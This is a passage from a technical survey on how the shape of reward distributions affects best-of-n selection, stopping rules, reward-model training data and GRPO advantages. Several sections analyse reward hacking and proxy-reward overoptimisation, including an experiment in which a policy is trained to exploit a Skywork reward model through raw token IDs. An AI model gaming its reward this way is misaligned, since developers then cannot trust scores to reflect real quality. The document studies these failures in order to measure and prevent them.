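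Rare failures can also cause VarBoN to allocate samples poorly. In an earlier example, a 5% failure rate raised a model's standard deviation from 1 to 2.39 but barely changed its best answers. VarBoN would give a prompt with these failures 2.4 times as many extra samples as a similar prompt without them, even though the benefit per sample would be almost the same for both.

But VarBoN also ignores the best reward already found, a weakness unrelated to the shape of the distribution. If one of the first 90 answers to a prompt is exceptionally good, more samples will rarely beat it and would be better used on other prompts.

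A comparison of density estimates helps separate these two explanations. The researchers ran *AdaBoN* with a Gaussian fit instead of kernel density estimation. This version uses the mean, the standard deviation and the best reward so far, but not skewness. Its median win rate against equal allocation on AlpacaEval was 0.51 to 0.61, higher than VarBoN's for every pair. Much of AdaBoN's advantage over VarBoN therefore seems to come from accounting for the current best reward.

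Kernel density estimation helped further, mainly for Qwen, where it raised the median from 0.53 to 0.60 with RM-Mistral and from 0.53 to 0.62 with FsfairX. For Mistral and Llama, the medians of the two versions differed by at most 0.03. Across all three datasets, kernel density estimation gave the highest median in 29 of 36 cases.

A skew-normal fit, which adds a parameter for asymmetry to the Gaussian, usually did worst. For Qwen, its median was below 0.50 with every reward model and dataset. The fit may do poorly because a single parameter controls the asymmetry of the whole curve, so a few very low scores can make the fitted upper tail too short. The method would then underestimate the value of further samples for that prompt. (One appendix calls this a Gumbel fit, but the results table and the main text call it skew-normal.)

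All these results concern the reward models' scores. The experiments did not check whether the selected answers were really better.

### Deciding when to stop

*AdaBoN* needs several prompts because it works by moving samples between them. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* points out that with a single prompt, *AdaBoN* would always use the whole budget and take two rounds of generation instead of one. Stopping rules determine separately for each prompt whether another answer is worth generating.

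If the reward distribution is known and each answer carries a penalty c, the best rule is to keep drawing answers until the highest reward reaches a threshold z, where the expected improvement from one more answer equals c. Economists call this the Pandora's box problem. With c = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 0.90 for normal rewards, 1.30 for the right-skewed example and 0.52 for the left-skewed one. Reaching these thresholds takes an average of 5.5, 10 and 2.6 answers, respectively. Someone who assumed all three distributions were normal would stop too early on the right-skewed prompt and too late on the left-skewed one.

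*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies this rule to language models, generating answers one at a time and estimating the threshold from the rewards so far.

*BEACON* also generates one answer at a time. It assumes rewards are Gaussian with an unknown mean and standard deviation, starts with three answers, and updates its estimates after each new one. The table compares it with best-of-32, and both methods use a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model. The mathematics columns show accuracy, and the AlpacaEval columns show win rates against GPT-4.

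| Language model | Samples, mathematics | Accuracy / best-of-32 | Samples, AlpacaEval | Win rate / best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.8 | 32.8% / 33.4% | 14.5 | 23.5% / 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 | 54.0% / 55.2% | 7.8 | 33.5% / 36.0% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 5.0 | 94.8% / 95.5% | 4.0 | 92.8% / 94.0% |

Any method that stops early could achieve part of this reduction, because the last few of 32 samples add little. The paper's plots also show *BEACON* ahead in accuracy and reward when best-of-n uses the same average number of samples, which is a fairer comparison.

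Negative skewness is a problem for this method because very low scores inflate the estimated standard deviation, which tends to prolong sampling even though the upper tail has not changed. According to the paper, replacing these scores with the estimated mean consistently brought the stopping points closer to the true optimum.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* gives an idea of how much it costs not to know the distribution. It uses at most two batches of answers and measures reward by percentile within the prompt, so the expected improvement from N more answers has the same simple formula for every continuous distribution. If the best answer so far is at percentile u, the improvement is

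N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1).

Because u is unknown, the researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the upper half of the first batch's scores. They then correct the estimate with a model trained on rewards for other prompts, because the fitted curve tends to place the best answer too high, which would make the method stop too soon.

Uncertainty about u also affects the expected gain, even if the estimate of u is right on average. Suppose the best answer is equally likely to be at the 95th or the 99th percentile. Forty more answers would then raise the best answer's percentile by 1.5 points on average, but the formula gives only 1.3 points when applied to the average percentile of 97.

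Simulations of the method covered 24 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset, with 100 prompts per combination and 960 scored answers per prompt. When savings were measured only by the number of answers, the method matched the average percentile of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer answers. A version given the true percentile of the best answer saved 25.0%. The method therefore missed about 60% of the possible saving because its estimate of the distribution was imperfect. The reported savings are averages over all 24 combinations, so they don't show whether the distribution was harder to estimate for skewed prompts.

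### Choosing which answers to pair

Developers also use best-of-n to produce training data for reward models. They sample N answers to a prompt, mark the best as chosen, and pair it with a rejected answer, either one picked at random from the others or the worst one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, from May 2026, examined what reward models learn from such pairs.

The theory is simplest if the rejected answer comes from a separate draw. When it is a random answer, the reward that best fits the data is the logarithm of how much more often best-of-N picks an answer than the original model does. For continuous rewards and an answer at percentile u, this equals

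(N − 1) log u + a constant.

The learned reward keeps the ranking of the original rewards but not the distances between them. Since the percentile u is uniform, log u has a left-skewed exponential distribution with a skewness of −2. A reward model that fitted these data perfectly would therefore give left-skewed scores on every prompt, whatever the shape of the rewards used to label the pairs.

If the rejected answer is instead the worst of N separate answers, the formula becomes (N − 1) log(u/(1 − u)), which gives a symmetric distribution. The choice of rejected answers could be one cause of the negative skewness that researchers have measured. This is a conjecture, because developers usually take both answers from the same N, and a trained network only approximates the ideal reward.

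Larger values of N make the chosen answer better but don't always produce a better reward model. They widen the gaps between learned rewards, which makes the correct order easier to learn, but they also concentrate the comparisons on a few extreme answers. When rewards have a long lower tail, best-versus-worst pairs increasingly compare good answers with obvious failures as N grows, and the model learns little from these pairs about the difference between good and excellent answers. If 5% of answers fail, the worst answer is a failure in 10% of pairs at N = 2 and 56% at N = 16. If the rejected answer is chosen at random instead, it is a failure in about 5% of pairs at N = 16.

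In experiments with UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, a larger N helped when there were few pairs. N = 16 with 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as N = 2 with 8,192 pairs, using a quarter as many preference labels but twice as many generated answers. Best-versus-worst pairs did better than best-versus-random pairs in small datasets and about equally well in large ones. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

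The researchers also changed the shape of the score distribution by adding or removing answers in a chosen percentile range before forming pairs with N = 4. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding answers around the 15th percentile improved accuracy, while adding answers around the 85th substantially reduced it. On GSM8K, the grade-school math problems, removing answers from the middle of the range helped and adding high-scoring ones hurt.

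They explain these results by noting that the learned gap between two answers depends on their percentiles, so it widens when more answers fall between them. For a safety reward model, the important gap is between harmful and acceptable answers, and extra mediocre answers widen it. Low-scoring answers can therefore be useful in training data even though best-of-n would never select them.

### A scaling law for average gains

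Aouad and colleagues studied how much a reward model can improve answers when it has learned from a limited number of comparisons. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ, they proved that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the average KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the probability that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K is the one derived in the previous section. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and no policy can do better than choosing the best of these.

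To test the dependence on M, they trained proxy reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then applied best-of-n to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy, they averaged the gold reward over the prompts and recorded the gain at the best n. They repeated this with exponential tilting, with noisy labels and with larger proxies, for ten settings in all.

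In each setting, the curve a + b√(log M) closely fit the peak gains of ten proxies, with R² (the share of variation that the curve explains) between 0.95 and 0.99. The close fit is surprising because the four reward distributions inspected were left-skewed rather than Gaussian.

However, a good fit is weak evidence that the shape of the distribution doesn't matter. If rewards had an exponential upper tail, the same reasoning would give gains proportional to log M instead of √(log M). The two are hard to tell apart over the range of M in the experiment, where a straight line in log M stays close to the √(log M) curve, within about 4% of the curve's total rise. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, R² was 0.992 for √(log M) and 0.990 for log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted better by a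 small but statistically significant margin.

Both a and b are also free parameters, so if skewness reduced every gain by 10%, their fitted values would shrink by 10% and R² would stay the same.

Averaging over prompts can also hide differences in the shape of their reward distributions. Suppose half the prompts have the right-skewed exponential distribution and half have its mirror image. At n = 4, 16 and 64, their average best-of-n gain is 0.92, 1.66 and 2.36, compared with 1.03, 1.77 and 2.34 for normal rewards. The average curve looks almost normal, although at n = 64 the right-skewed half gains nearly four times as much as the other half.

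Aouad and colleagues did not report how gains varied with the skewness of individual prompts, and they left the theory for other reward distributions to future work. They also did not test the law with human preferences or with models trained on the rewards. Their data could be used to test the effect of shape directly by sorting the 128 prompts by skewness, dividing each prompt's gains by its own standard deviation, and comparing them at every n.

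## Theory and tests of errors among the highest-scored answers

Best-of-n and exponential tilting raise the proxy reward, but developers want true quality. Each answer's score can be written as

proxy reward = true quality + error.

A very high score can come from an excellent answer, a large positive error, or both. If quality and error are independent and Gaussian with equal variances, an answer's expected quality is above average by half as much as its score is, so an answer that scores 4 points above the mean is on average 2 points better than the average answer. Under these assumptions, expected quality keeps rising with the score. It may stop rising if extreme errors are more common than under a Gaussian, or if bad answers have larger errors than good ones.

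### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied training that maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty on KL divergence. They define a distribution as heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than exp(−tx) for every t above zero. By this definition, a Laplace distribution is light-tailed and a Student-t distribution is heavy-tailed.

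If the proxy rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any reward M, however high, and any KL limit, however low, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL below the limit. The earlier policy that occasionally picked answers with enormous rewards is an example. In the general proof, the policy raises the probability of scores above some threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, while the KL it adds shrinks to zero as t grows.

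If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with near-zero KL can't have much higher average quality than the reference policy. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while quality stays where it started, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The result doesn't require errors to be independent of quality. But it shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues thought training was more likely to increase both reward and KL than to find them.

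Their more reassuring theorem does need independence. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then a weak enough KL penalty can raise average quality to any level. The tilting formula suggests why. Since

exp(β × proxy reward) = exp(β × quality) × exp(β × error),

tilting by the proxy changes the distribution of quality exactly as tilting by a perfect reward would, provided that both factors have finite averages. The errors don't reduce the quality gained at a given β, but they do increase the KL. With equal Gaussian variances, half of the KL goes into selecting for larger errors.

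Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence does not seem to hold in practice. For instance, a reward model that sometimes greatly overrates confident wrong answers makes larger errors on bad answers than on good ones.

### Testing reward models for heavy tails

To check whether real rewards are heavy-tailed, the same researchers used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, which Llama 7B-chat wrote from random five-token openings. The scores were skewed to the left and looked roughly Gaussian in the upper tail, with no sign of heavy tails. When the same reward model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the scores were skewed slightly to the right and had heavier tails than a Gaussian, but the tests were inconclusive about whether the distribution was heavy-tailed.

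The direction of skew therefore differed between random tokens and text from a language model. This fits the earlier suggestion that the positive skew Christian and colleagues found across whole vocabularies might reverse for answers a model would write. But the random sequences were also much longer, at 1,024 tokens, so length could explain part of the difference.

A sample of 16,000 texts provides little information about texts too rare to appear in it, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Llama would almost never produce the best sequence they found, which had a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats but gain only about 0.026 points of reward. With Gaussian rewards, tilting gains 5.2 standard deviations at the same KL.

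These tests measured the tail of the proxy reward, not the tail of the error. A light-tailed proxy suggests light-tailed errors, because heavy tails in quality and error would have to cancel almost exactly for their sum to be light-tailed. But light-tailed errors can still depend on quality.

### Why best-of-n is less exposed

Best-of-n is less exposed because, as noted earlier, it multiplies any answer's probability by at most n. Zhang and colleagues express this limit with Rényi divergence. The version of order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, taken over answers from the new policy. For best-of-n it is at most

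log(n² / (2n − 1)),

or 2.1 nats at n = 16, only slightly above the KL of 1.84 nats. In the earlier example, a policy chose answers with a reference probability of exp(−100) once in 1,000 times. Its KL was at most 0.1 nats, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 86 nats.

For a given tail shape, a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward. The bound does not cover true quality, which can still fall as n increases.

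Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on proxy rewards with artificially heavy tails and measuring quality with a stronger reward model. Quality first rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty as the policy moved away from the reference model, but it generally rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

The power transformation described earlier produced the heavy tails. It preserves the ranking, so the top 1% contained the same answers as before. The transformation changed only how strongly training responds to extreme scores.

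In another experiment, the heavy tail came from the reward model's mistakes. The researchers trained a small policy to attack a Skywork reward model by passing it token IDs directly, without the prompt. With a KL penalty, the Skywork score kept rising while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. With a Rényi penalty, both scores tended to rise together and then level off.

### How an additional answer can lower quality

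For best-of-n, what matters is how average quality changes with the score's percentile u within the prompt. *Whether or Where?* calls this curve Q(u). The expected quality of best-of-n is a weighted average of Q(u), with the weights n·u^(n−1) from the earlier formula for expected reward. Increasing the number of answers from n to n + 1 changes expected quality by

∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the small change in the curve at u. The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the first n answers all score below percentile u and the new one scores above it. In that case, the selected answer moves past u and its expected quality changes by dQ(u).

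If the curve never falls, every contribution to the integral is zero or positive, so more samples can't reduce expected quality. Expected quality can therefore decline only if higher-scoring answers are worse on average over some range of percentiles. The paper also proves that as n increases, expected quality changes direction no more often than the curve does. If the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, a developer can safely stop at the first n where another answer doesn't help.

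Where a reward model's errors occur in the score range determines which values of n they affect in best-of-n selection. Suppose a reward model errs only in the top 0.1% of scores, and each answer is either correct or incorrect. The errors can change the accuracy of best-of-32 by at most 3.2 percentage points, because 32 answers rarely include one from the top 0.1%. At n = 1,000, they can change accuracy by up to 63 points. A test with 32 answers per prompt therefore can't show that best-of-1,000 is safe.

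### Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t errors

Suppose half the answers to a prompt are correct, with quality 1, and the rest are incorrect, with quality 0. Each score is the answer's quality plus an error that is independent of quality and has density f. An answer with score s has an error of s − 1 if it is correct and s if it is incorrect, so by Bayes' rule the odds that it is correct are f(s − 1)/f(s). The table gives the corresponding probability for several values of s.

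| Distribution of errors | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 98.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 55% | 50% |

A Gaussian error of 20 is vastly less likely than one of 19, so an answer that scores 20 is almost certainly correct. With Laplace errors, each additional point of error divides the likelihood by e, about 2.7, so the odds that an answer is correct are the same for every score above 1. With Student-t errors, 20 is nearly as likely as 19, so a score of 20 is hardly any evidence that the answer is correct. The probability of correctness under Student-t errors peaks at 76% near a score of 2.3, then falls back to the 50% of a random answer.

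*Whether or Where?* proves a general version for bounded quality and independent errors. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error density falls far out in the upper tail. As n grows, the average true quality of best-of-n approaches the average for the reference answers when each is weighted in proportion to exp(λ × true quality). For Gaussian errors, λ is infinite and quality approaches the best possible. For Laplace errors with scale b, λ is 1/b and quality levels off above the reference average. For Student-t errors, λ is zero and quality returns to the reference average.

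### Positive skewness does not identify bad errors

All three error distributions in the table are symmetric, so skewness in the errors can't explain the different outcomes. Positive skewness of the proxy reward neither proves nor rules out heavy-tailed error.

Suppose 10% of answers are correct and score 3 standard deviations higher on average than incorrect ones. With Gaussian errors, the proxy has a skewness of +0.80, as calculated in the second section. Errors from a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, give the proxy the same mean, standard deviation and skewness, because the calculation applies to any symmetric errors with a finite third moment.

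With Gaussian errors, an answer that outscores all but about one in 2,100 answers is correct more than 99.9% of the time. With the Student-t errors, the probability of being correct peaks at 92% at a lower score, falls to 59% by this point and eventually returns to 10% as scores rise further.

If 90% of answers are correct instead, both proxies have a skewness of −0.80, and the highest scores still identify correct answers only when the errors are Gaussian. A left-skewed reward distribution therefore doesn't rule out heavy-tailed errors either. A heavy upper tail in the proxy may be harmless if it comes from a few exceptionally good answers.

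### Larger errors on worse answers

Gaussian errors can also cause a decline if their variance depends on quality. At very high scores, a difference in standard deviation matters more than a difference in mean, because the logarithm of a Gaussian density falls with the square of the score divided by the variance. As n grows, best-of-n selects more often from the quality level with the largest error variance. If the worst answers have the most variable scores, best-of-n at large n does worse than choosing at random.

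*Whether or Where?* checked the theory in 162 simulated settings, with n up to 512. The main 54 used uniformly distributed quality, several error distributions and six strengths of correlation between quality and score. The rest changed the quality distribution or made errors multiply quality instead of adding to it. Quality showed a statistically clear decline in 24 of the main 54 settings, all of which used Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. Quality kept rising with Gaussian errors, and Laplace errors produced no clear decline.

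Quality also did not decline by n = 512 when errors followed a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, although it must eventually return to the average. This distribution is so close to a Gaussian that the decline starts only at a much larger n. Knowing that errors are technically heavy-tailed therefore isn't enough to set a useful limit on n.

Twelve more simulations used Gaussian errors whose variance depended on quality. In four of the six where worse answers had larger errors, average quality clearly fell as n increased. The largest fall was 1.94 points, on a quality scale from about −1.73 to 1.73, which left best-of-n worse than random selection. In one setting where quality fell, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so a proxy can compare pairs of answers accurately and still select badly at large n.

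### Where real selection failed

The simulations used known errors. *Whether or Where?* also looked for declines in real answers. It started with 256 answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Four reward models scored the answers with and without the question, giving 16 combinations of dataset, reward model and format.

With the question included, no combination had a statistically clear decline. The clearest failure came from the Tulu 3 reward model when it saw only the answers to MATH-500. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen 0.060 by n = 256 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.088). The curve of correctness against score percentile also turned down, and answers in the top 1% of scores were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than average. When the model also saw the question, answers in the top 1% were correct 5.4 points more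 often than average.

The missing question was probably not the only cause of the drop in accuracy. The answer-only input also changed the chat format, which may have affected the reward model's scores. When the researchers masked the question but kept the usual conversation format, accuracy peaked at n = 96 and then fell by only 0.008, a statistically insignificant amount. With Skywork's 4-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on the same answers kept improving up to n = 256 without the question.

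The broadest test used public data with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. It covered 13 learned reward models on five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and short programming problems. In six of the 65 pairings of reward model and task, all on the programming task, the top eighth of answers by score was correct less often than average.

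On these programming problems, Eurus-RM-7B did best at n = 2 and lost 0.059 in accuracy by n = 32. Three other reward models did worse than random selection from the start, with accuracy falling by 0.171 for InternLM2-7B, 0.165 for Starling-7B and 0.076 for Nemotron-340B. Best-of-2 depends on the whole distribution, so errors confined to the extreme tail can't explain an immediate loss. These three models tended to score incorrect programs above correct ones even in ordinary comparisons.

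Kwa and colleagues had also used a 7-billion-parameter Starling model when they found light tails on general text. Whether or not the versions match, that result is a poor substitute for checking whether the highest-scoring programs work.

### Competition between correct and incorrect answers

When answers are either correct or incorrect, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* builds its theory on this observation. If a share p of answers are correct, n samples give a comparison between the highest score among about np correct answers and the highest among about n(1 − p) incorrect ones.

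Let q be the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. Best-of-2 succeeds if both answers are correct, or if only one is correct and it scores higher, so its accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p)q. This exceeds the single-answer accuracy p by p(1 − p)(2q − 1), so the second answer helps whenever q is above one half. At very large n, the top-scored answer comes from whichever group, correct or incorrect, has the longer upper tail. There are four possible patterns, depending on whether q is above or below one half and which group has the longer tail.

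| | Correct answers have the longer upper tail | Incorrect answers have the longer upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| q above one half | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| q below one half | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy keeps falling |

If both groups are Gaussian, the one with the larger standard deviation has the longer upper tail. When correct answers have the higher mean μ_c but the smaller standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w, the expected maxima meet near

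n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

In an earlier example, the means were 2 and 0 and the standard deviations were 1 and 1.5, which gives n* = exp(8), or about 3,000. If the standard deviation of incorrect answers were 2 instead, n* would be only about 7. Small errors in the estimated standard deviations can therefore make the formula useless for setting a limit.

The paper compares this Gaussian model with real scores for mathematics answers. Across 18 pairings of a reward model with a set of answers, correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. About 71% of individual problems met both conditions, so the Gaussian model predicts that accuracy will eventually fall on most problems.

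But variance can be a misleading guide to the upper tail when scores are skewed. For one reward model on GSM8K, the means were 0.42 and −0.86 and the variances 0.37 and 1.3, which puts n* at about 18. The incorrect scores had a skewness of −1.2, so much of their variance probably came from very bad answers, which never win best-of-n. Their upper tail could be considerably shorter than a Gaussian's, and the true turning point later or absent. (The paper does not say whether these statistics pool scores from different problems.)

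The Gaussian also fitted the scores poorly in many cases. For Pythia-12B's answers to MATH problems, scored by an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the Gaussian passed the Anderson–Darling test for 41% of groups of correct answers and 9% of groups of incorrect ones. A skew-normal distribution passed for 56% and 41%, respectively. The paper describes all nine fitted distributions as max-stable, but only the Gumbel is, and it passed for 14% and 16%. The general theory requires only the weaker condition that the maxima of large samples settle into one of three standard shapes, which is true of the Gaussian and many skewed distributions.

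In practice, average accuracy kept rising. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. On the problems where the researchers identified reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Gains on other problems can therefore hide severe losses in the average, although selecting problems because their accuracy declined makes the losses look larger.

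The paper also proposes a stopping rule that needs no correctness labels. It fits two Gaussians to the scores so far and assumes the one with the higher mean represents correct answers. If the other Gaussian is wider, sampling stops once the number of answers reaches the estimated n*. With a planned budget of 8,192 answers, this rule used 28% fewer samples for the same Skywork model, with accuracy almost unchanged at 39.4%. Accuracy on the reward-hacking problems rose from 4.9% to 8.6%, so the rule prevented only part of the decline.

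The assumption about means is usually right, since correct answers had the higher mean on 89% of problems. But a two-Gaussian fit can split one skewed group in two, making a long lower tail look like a wide group of incorrect answers. Sampling could then stop early even though the upper tail is harmless.

### Adjusting the selection rule to the upper tail

*Best-of-Tails* uses all n answers but adjusts how strongly it favours high scores. The paper calls exponential weighting, as in soft best-of-n, optimistic because it relies heavily on high proxy rewards. The pessimistic alternative, Inference-Time Pessimism, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses weights that grow only linearly with the reward, which limits how much more likely a high-scoring answer can become.

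The method measures how closely the best answers crowd together near 1, the highest possible reward. With the scores in descending order and K of them in the top group, it calculates a Hill estimate, a standard measure of tail shape:

κ = average over the top K answers of log((1 − score of answer K + 1) / (1 − score of the answer)).

Suppose there are 16 answers and K is 4. If the best four scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.84, and the fifth is 0.68, κ is 1.73. If the best four are 0.84, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78, and the fifth is 0.76, κ is only 0.24.

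The method then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is usually the median κ over all prompts. Finally, it picks an answer with probability proportional to

(1 + (α − 1) × reward/λ)^(1/(α − 1)),

where λ is a temperature. As α approaches 1, this becomes exponential weighting, and at α = 2 it is linear. With λ = 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1 is 148 times as likely to be picked as one with a reward of 0.5 in the exponential case. The ratio is 2.9 at α = 1.5 and 1.8 at α = 2.

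In this paper, a "heavy tail" (a large κ) means that many answers score close to the maximum, rather than the usual meaning that a few have extreme scores. If the paper's model of the upper tail describes the whole distribution, κ = 4 gives rewards a skewness of −1.38, and κ = 0.25 gives +1.05. In that case, the paper's method is most cautious on prompts with negatively skewed rewards. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that negatively skewed rewards leave little to gain, since a small gain in proxy reward is less likely to justify the risk of selecting for errors.

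The experiments used three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per prompt. On GSM8K, MATH and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, optimistic selection tended to raise accuracy at first and then lower it as n increased. With Inference-Time Pessimism, accuracy levelled off early. *Best-of-Tails* reached higher accuracy than Inference-Time Pessimism and avoided the later decline seen with optimistic selection. The pattern was similar on general instructions, where another reward model measured quality.

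These results suggest that intermediate weighting can help, but the theory behind the choice of α uses the average size of the error over all reference answers. That average could be the same whether the answers in the upper tail are excellent or badly overrated. The Hill estimate is also noisy with fewer than 50 answers, and scores that fall into several clusters can distort it.

The estimate also depends on the reward scale. Squaring each answer's distance from 1 preserves the order of the answers but doubles κ. In the test on general instructions, where κ₀ was 0.1, this would raise α from 1.5 to about 1.67 for a prompt with κ = 0.1.

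### Scores alone or labelled outcomes

Methods such as *Best-of-Tails* need only proxy scores, so they can run on any prompt. *Whether or Where?* needs answers whose true quality is known. It checks whether the highest-scoring answers are correct more often than average and chooses a smaller n if they are not.

The researchers tested this on the 65 pairings of reward models and tasks. For each pairing, they chose a limit on n using half of the labelled data, measured its effect on the other half, then swapped the halves. The limit clearly improved accuracy in only 9 of the 130 tests. The correctness of the top eighth of answers predicted these cases with an AUC of 0.983. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the limit clearly helped gets a higher risk score than one where it did not, so 0.5 is chance. Ordinary ranking accuracy, which also needs labels, did about as well,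 at 0.972.

A label-free measure of the spread of the top scores had an AUC of 0.355, with a 95% interval (0.133 to 0.589) that included chance. This measure was not the Hill estimate from *Best-of-Tails*, which the researchers could not test fairly because they lacked the information needed to normalise the rewards. But the difficulty applies to any method based on scores alone, because swapping the correctness labels of the top-scoring answers would leave the score distribution and its skewness unchanged, while the quality of the selected answers could change completely.

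Labels are practical for mathematics and code, where a program can check answers, but expensive for stories or advice. They also helped only in the six programming pairings where the top answers were worse than average. Limiting n raised accuracy by an average of 0.092 in those six and 0.0085 across all 65 pairings. A softer version of best-of-n, which picks answers at random with a preference for high ranks, did almost as well. It gained 0.092 in the six and 0.0068 overall, without first identifying which pairings had a problem.

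## Training experiments with standardised, ranked and transformed rewards

GRPO changes the model itself, so the shape of the reward distribution affects what the model learns. To score an answer, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. This standardised score is called the answer's advantage.

### One success among eight answers

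Suppose a group has eight answers, one correct with a reward of 1 and seven incorrect with a reward of 0. The mean is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of √7 ≈ +2.65, and each incorrect answer gets −1/√7 ≈ −0.38. In a group with one failure and seven successes, the failure gets −2.65 and each success gets +0.38.

Advantages always sum to zero, so the one success gets as much weight as the seven failures together. The advantages have the same skewness as the rewards, +2.27. For pass/fail rewards, skewness equals the size of the positive advantage minus the size of the negative one, here 2.65 − 0.38.

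In *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this asymmetry in the first batch of a GRPO run, before any training, with 16 answers per prompt. The last column of the table applies the pass/fail formula from the second section to each subject's average accuracy.

| Subject | Accuracy | Measured skewness of advantages | Skewness by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
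| Physics | 48% | about 0 | +0.08 |
| Mathematics | 39% | +0.75 | +0.45 |
| Instruction following | 16% | +2.32 | +1.85 |

The measured figures pool all the prompts in a subject, but this is less misleading than pooling raw scores. Every group with both successes and failures has advantages with mean 0 and variance 1, so the pooled skewness of such groups is the average of their individual skewnesses. Groups whose answers all get the same reward add only zeros, which raises the pooled figure somewhat. In physics, hard prompts with positive skewness could still cancel out easy ones with negative skewness.

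Cheng and colleagues argue that the asymmetry harms training on hard tasks. The large positive advantages go to a few successes that may have little in common, and the small negative ones are spread over many different failures, some of which contain useful reasoning. Their method multiplies negative advantages by 0.2 in groups where the model's word choices are very unpredictable, and positive advantages by 0.5 where they are very predictable. In an unpredictable group with one success in eight attempts, each failure's advantage would shrink from −0.38 to −0.08.

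With Intern-S1-mini, the method averaged 54.2 points across a set of benchmarks, compared with 51.5 and 51.8 for two other methods that control unpredictability. However, the method chooses groups by their unpredictability, not their skewness, so the improvement is not clear evidence that skewed advantages were the problem.

### One extreme score among eight answers

When a reward model provides the scores, a single outlier also changes the advantages of all the other answers. The table shows a group of eight answers in which the worst scores either −2 or −10.

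| Score | Advantage if the worst score is −2 | Advantage if the worst score is −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.63 | +0.85 |
| 1 (two answers) | +0.82 | +0.57 |
| 0 (two answers) | 0 | +0.28 |
| −1 (two answers) | −0.82 | 0 |
| Worst | −1.63 | −2.55 |

The score of −10 lowers the mean by 1 point and almost triples the standard deviation. The advantage gap between the best answer and the next best shrinks from 0.82 to 0.28, and training no longer discourages the answers that scored −1. On a prompt with a long lower tail, training on groups that contain a failure therefore mostly reduces failures and does little to favour the best answers over good ones. An unusually good answer raises the mean instead. If the best answer scored 10 and the worst −2, answers that scored 0 would have an advantage of −0.28.

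Dividing by the standard deviation also limits the outlier's influence. In a group of G answers, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in magnitude, or 2.65 for eight answers. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the gap between the best answer and the next best would stay at 1 point, but the failure would have an advantage of −9 and might dominate the batch.

### How division changes the weight of each prompt

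Division also changes how much each prompt contributes to training. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated this effect exactly for pass/fail rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. An answer's gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that answer more likely. For each prompt, GRPO multiplies each answer's gradient by that answer's advantage, then averages the results over all G answers to get the update.

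Suppose k of the G answers are correct, and let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(G − k))/G. Correct answers have the advantage (1 − k/G)/σ and make up a share k/G of the group. Their total weight is therefore (k/G)(1 − k/G)/σ, which equals σ²/σ = σ. Incorrect answers have a total weight of −σ. This gives

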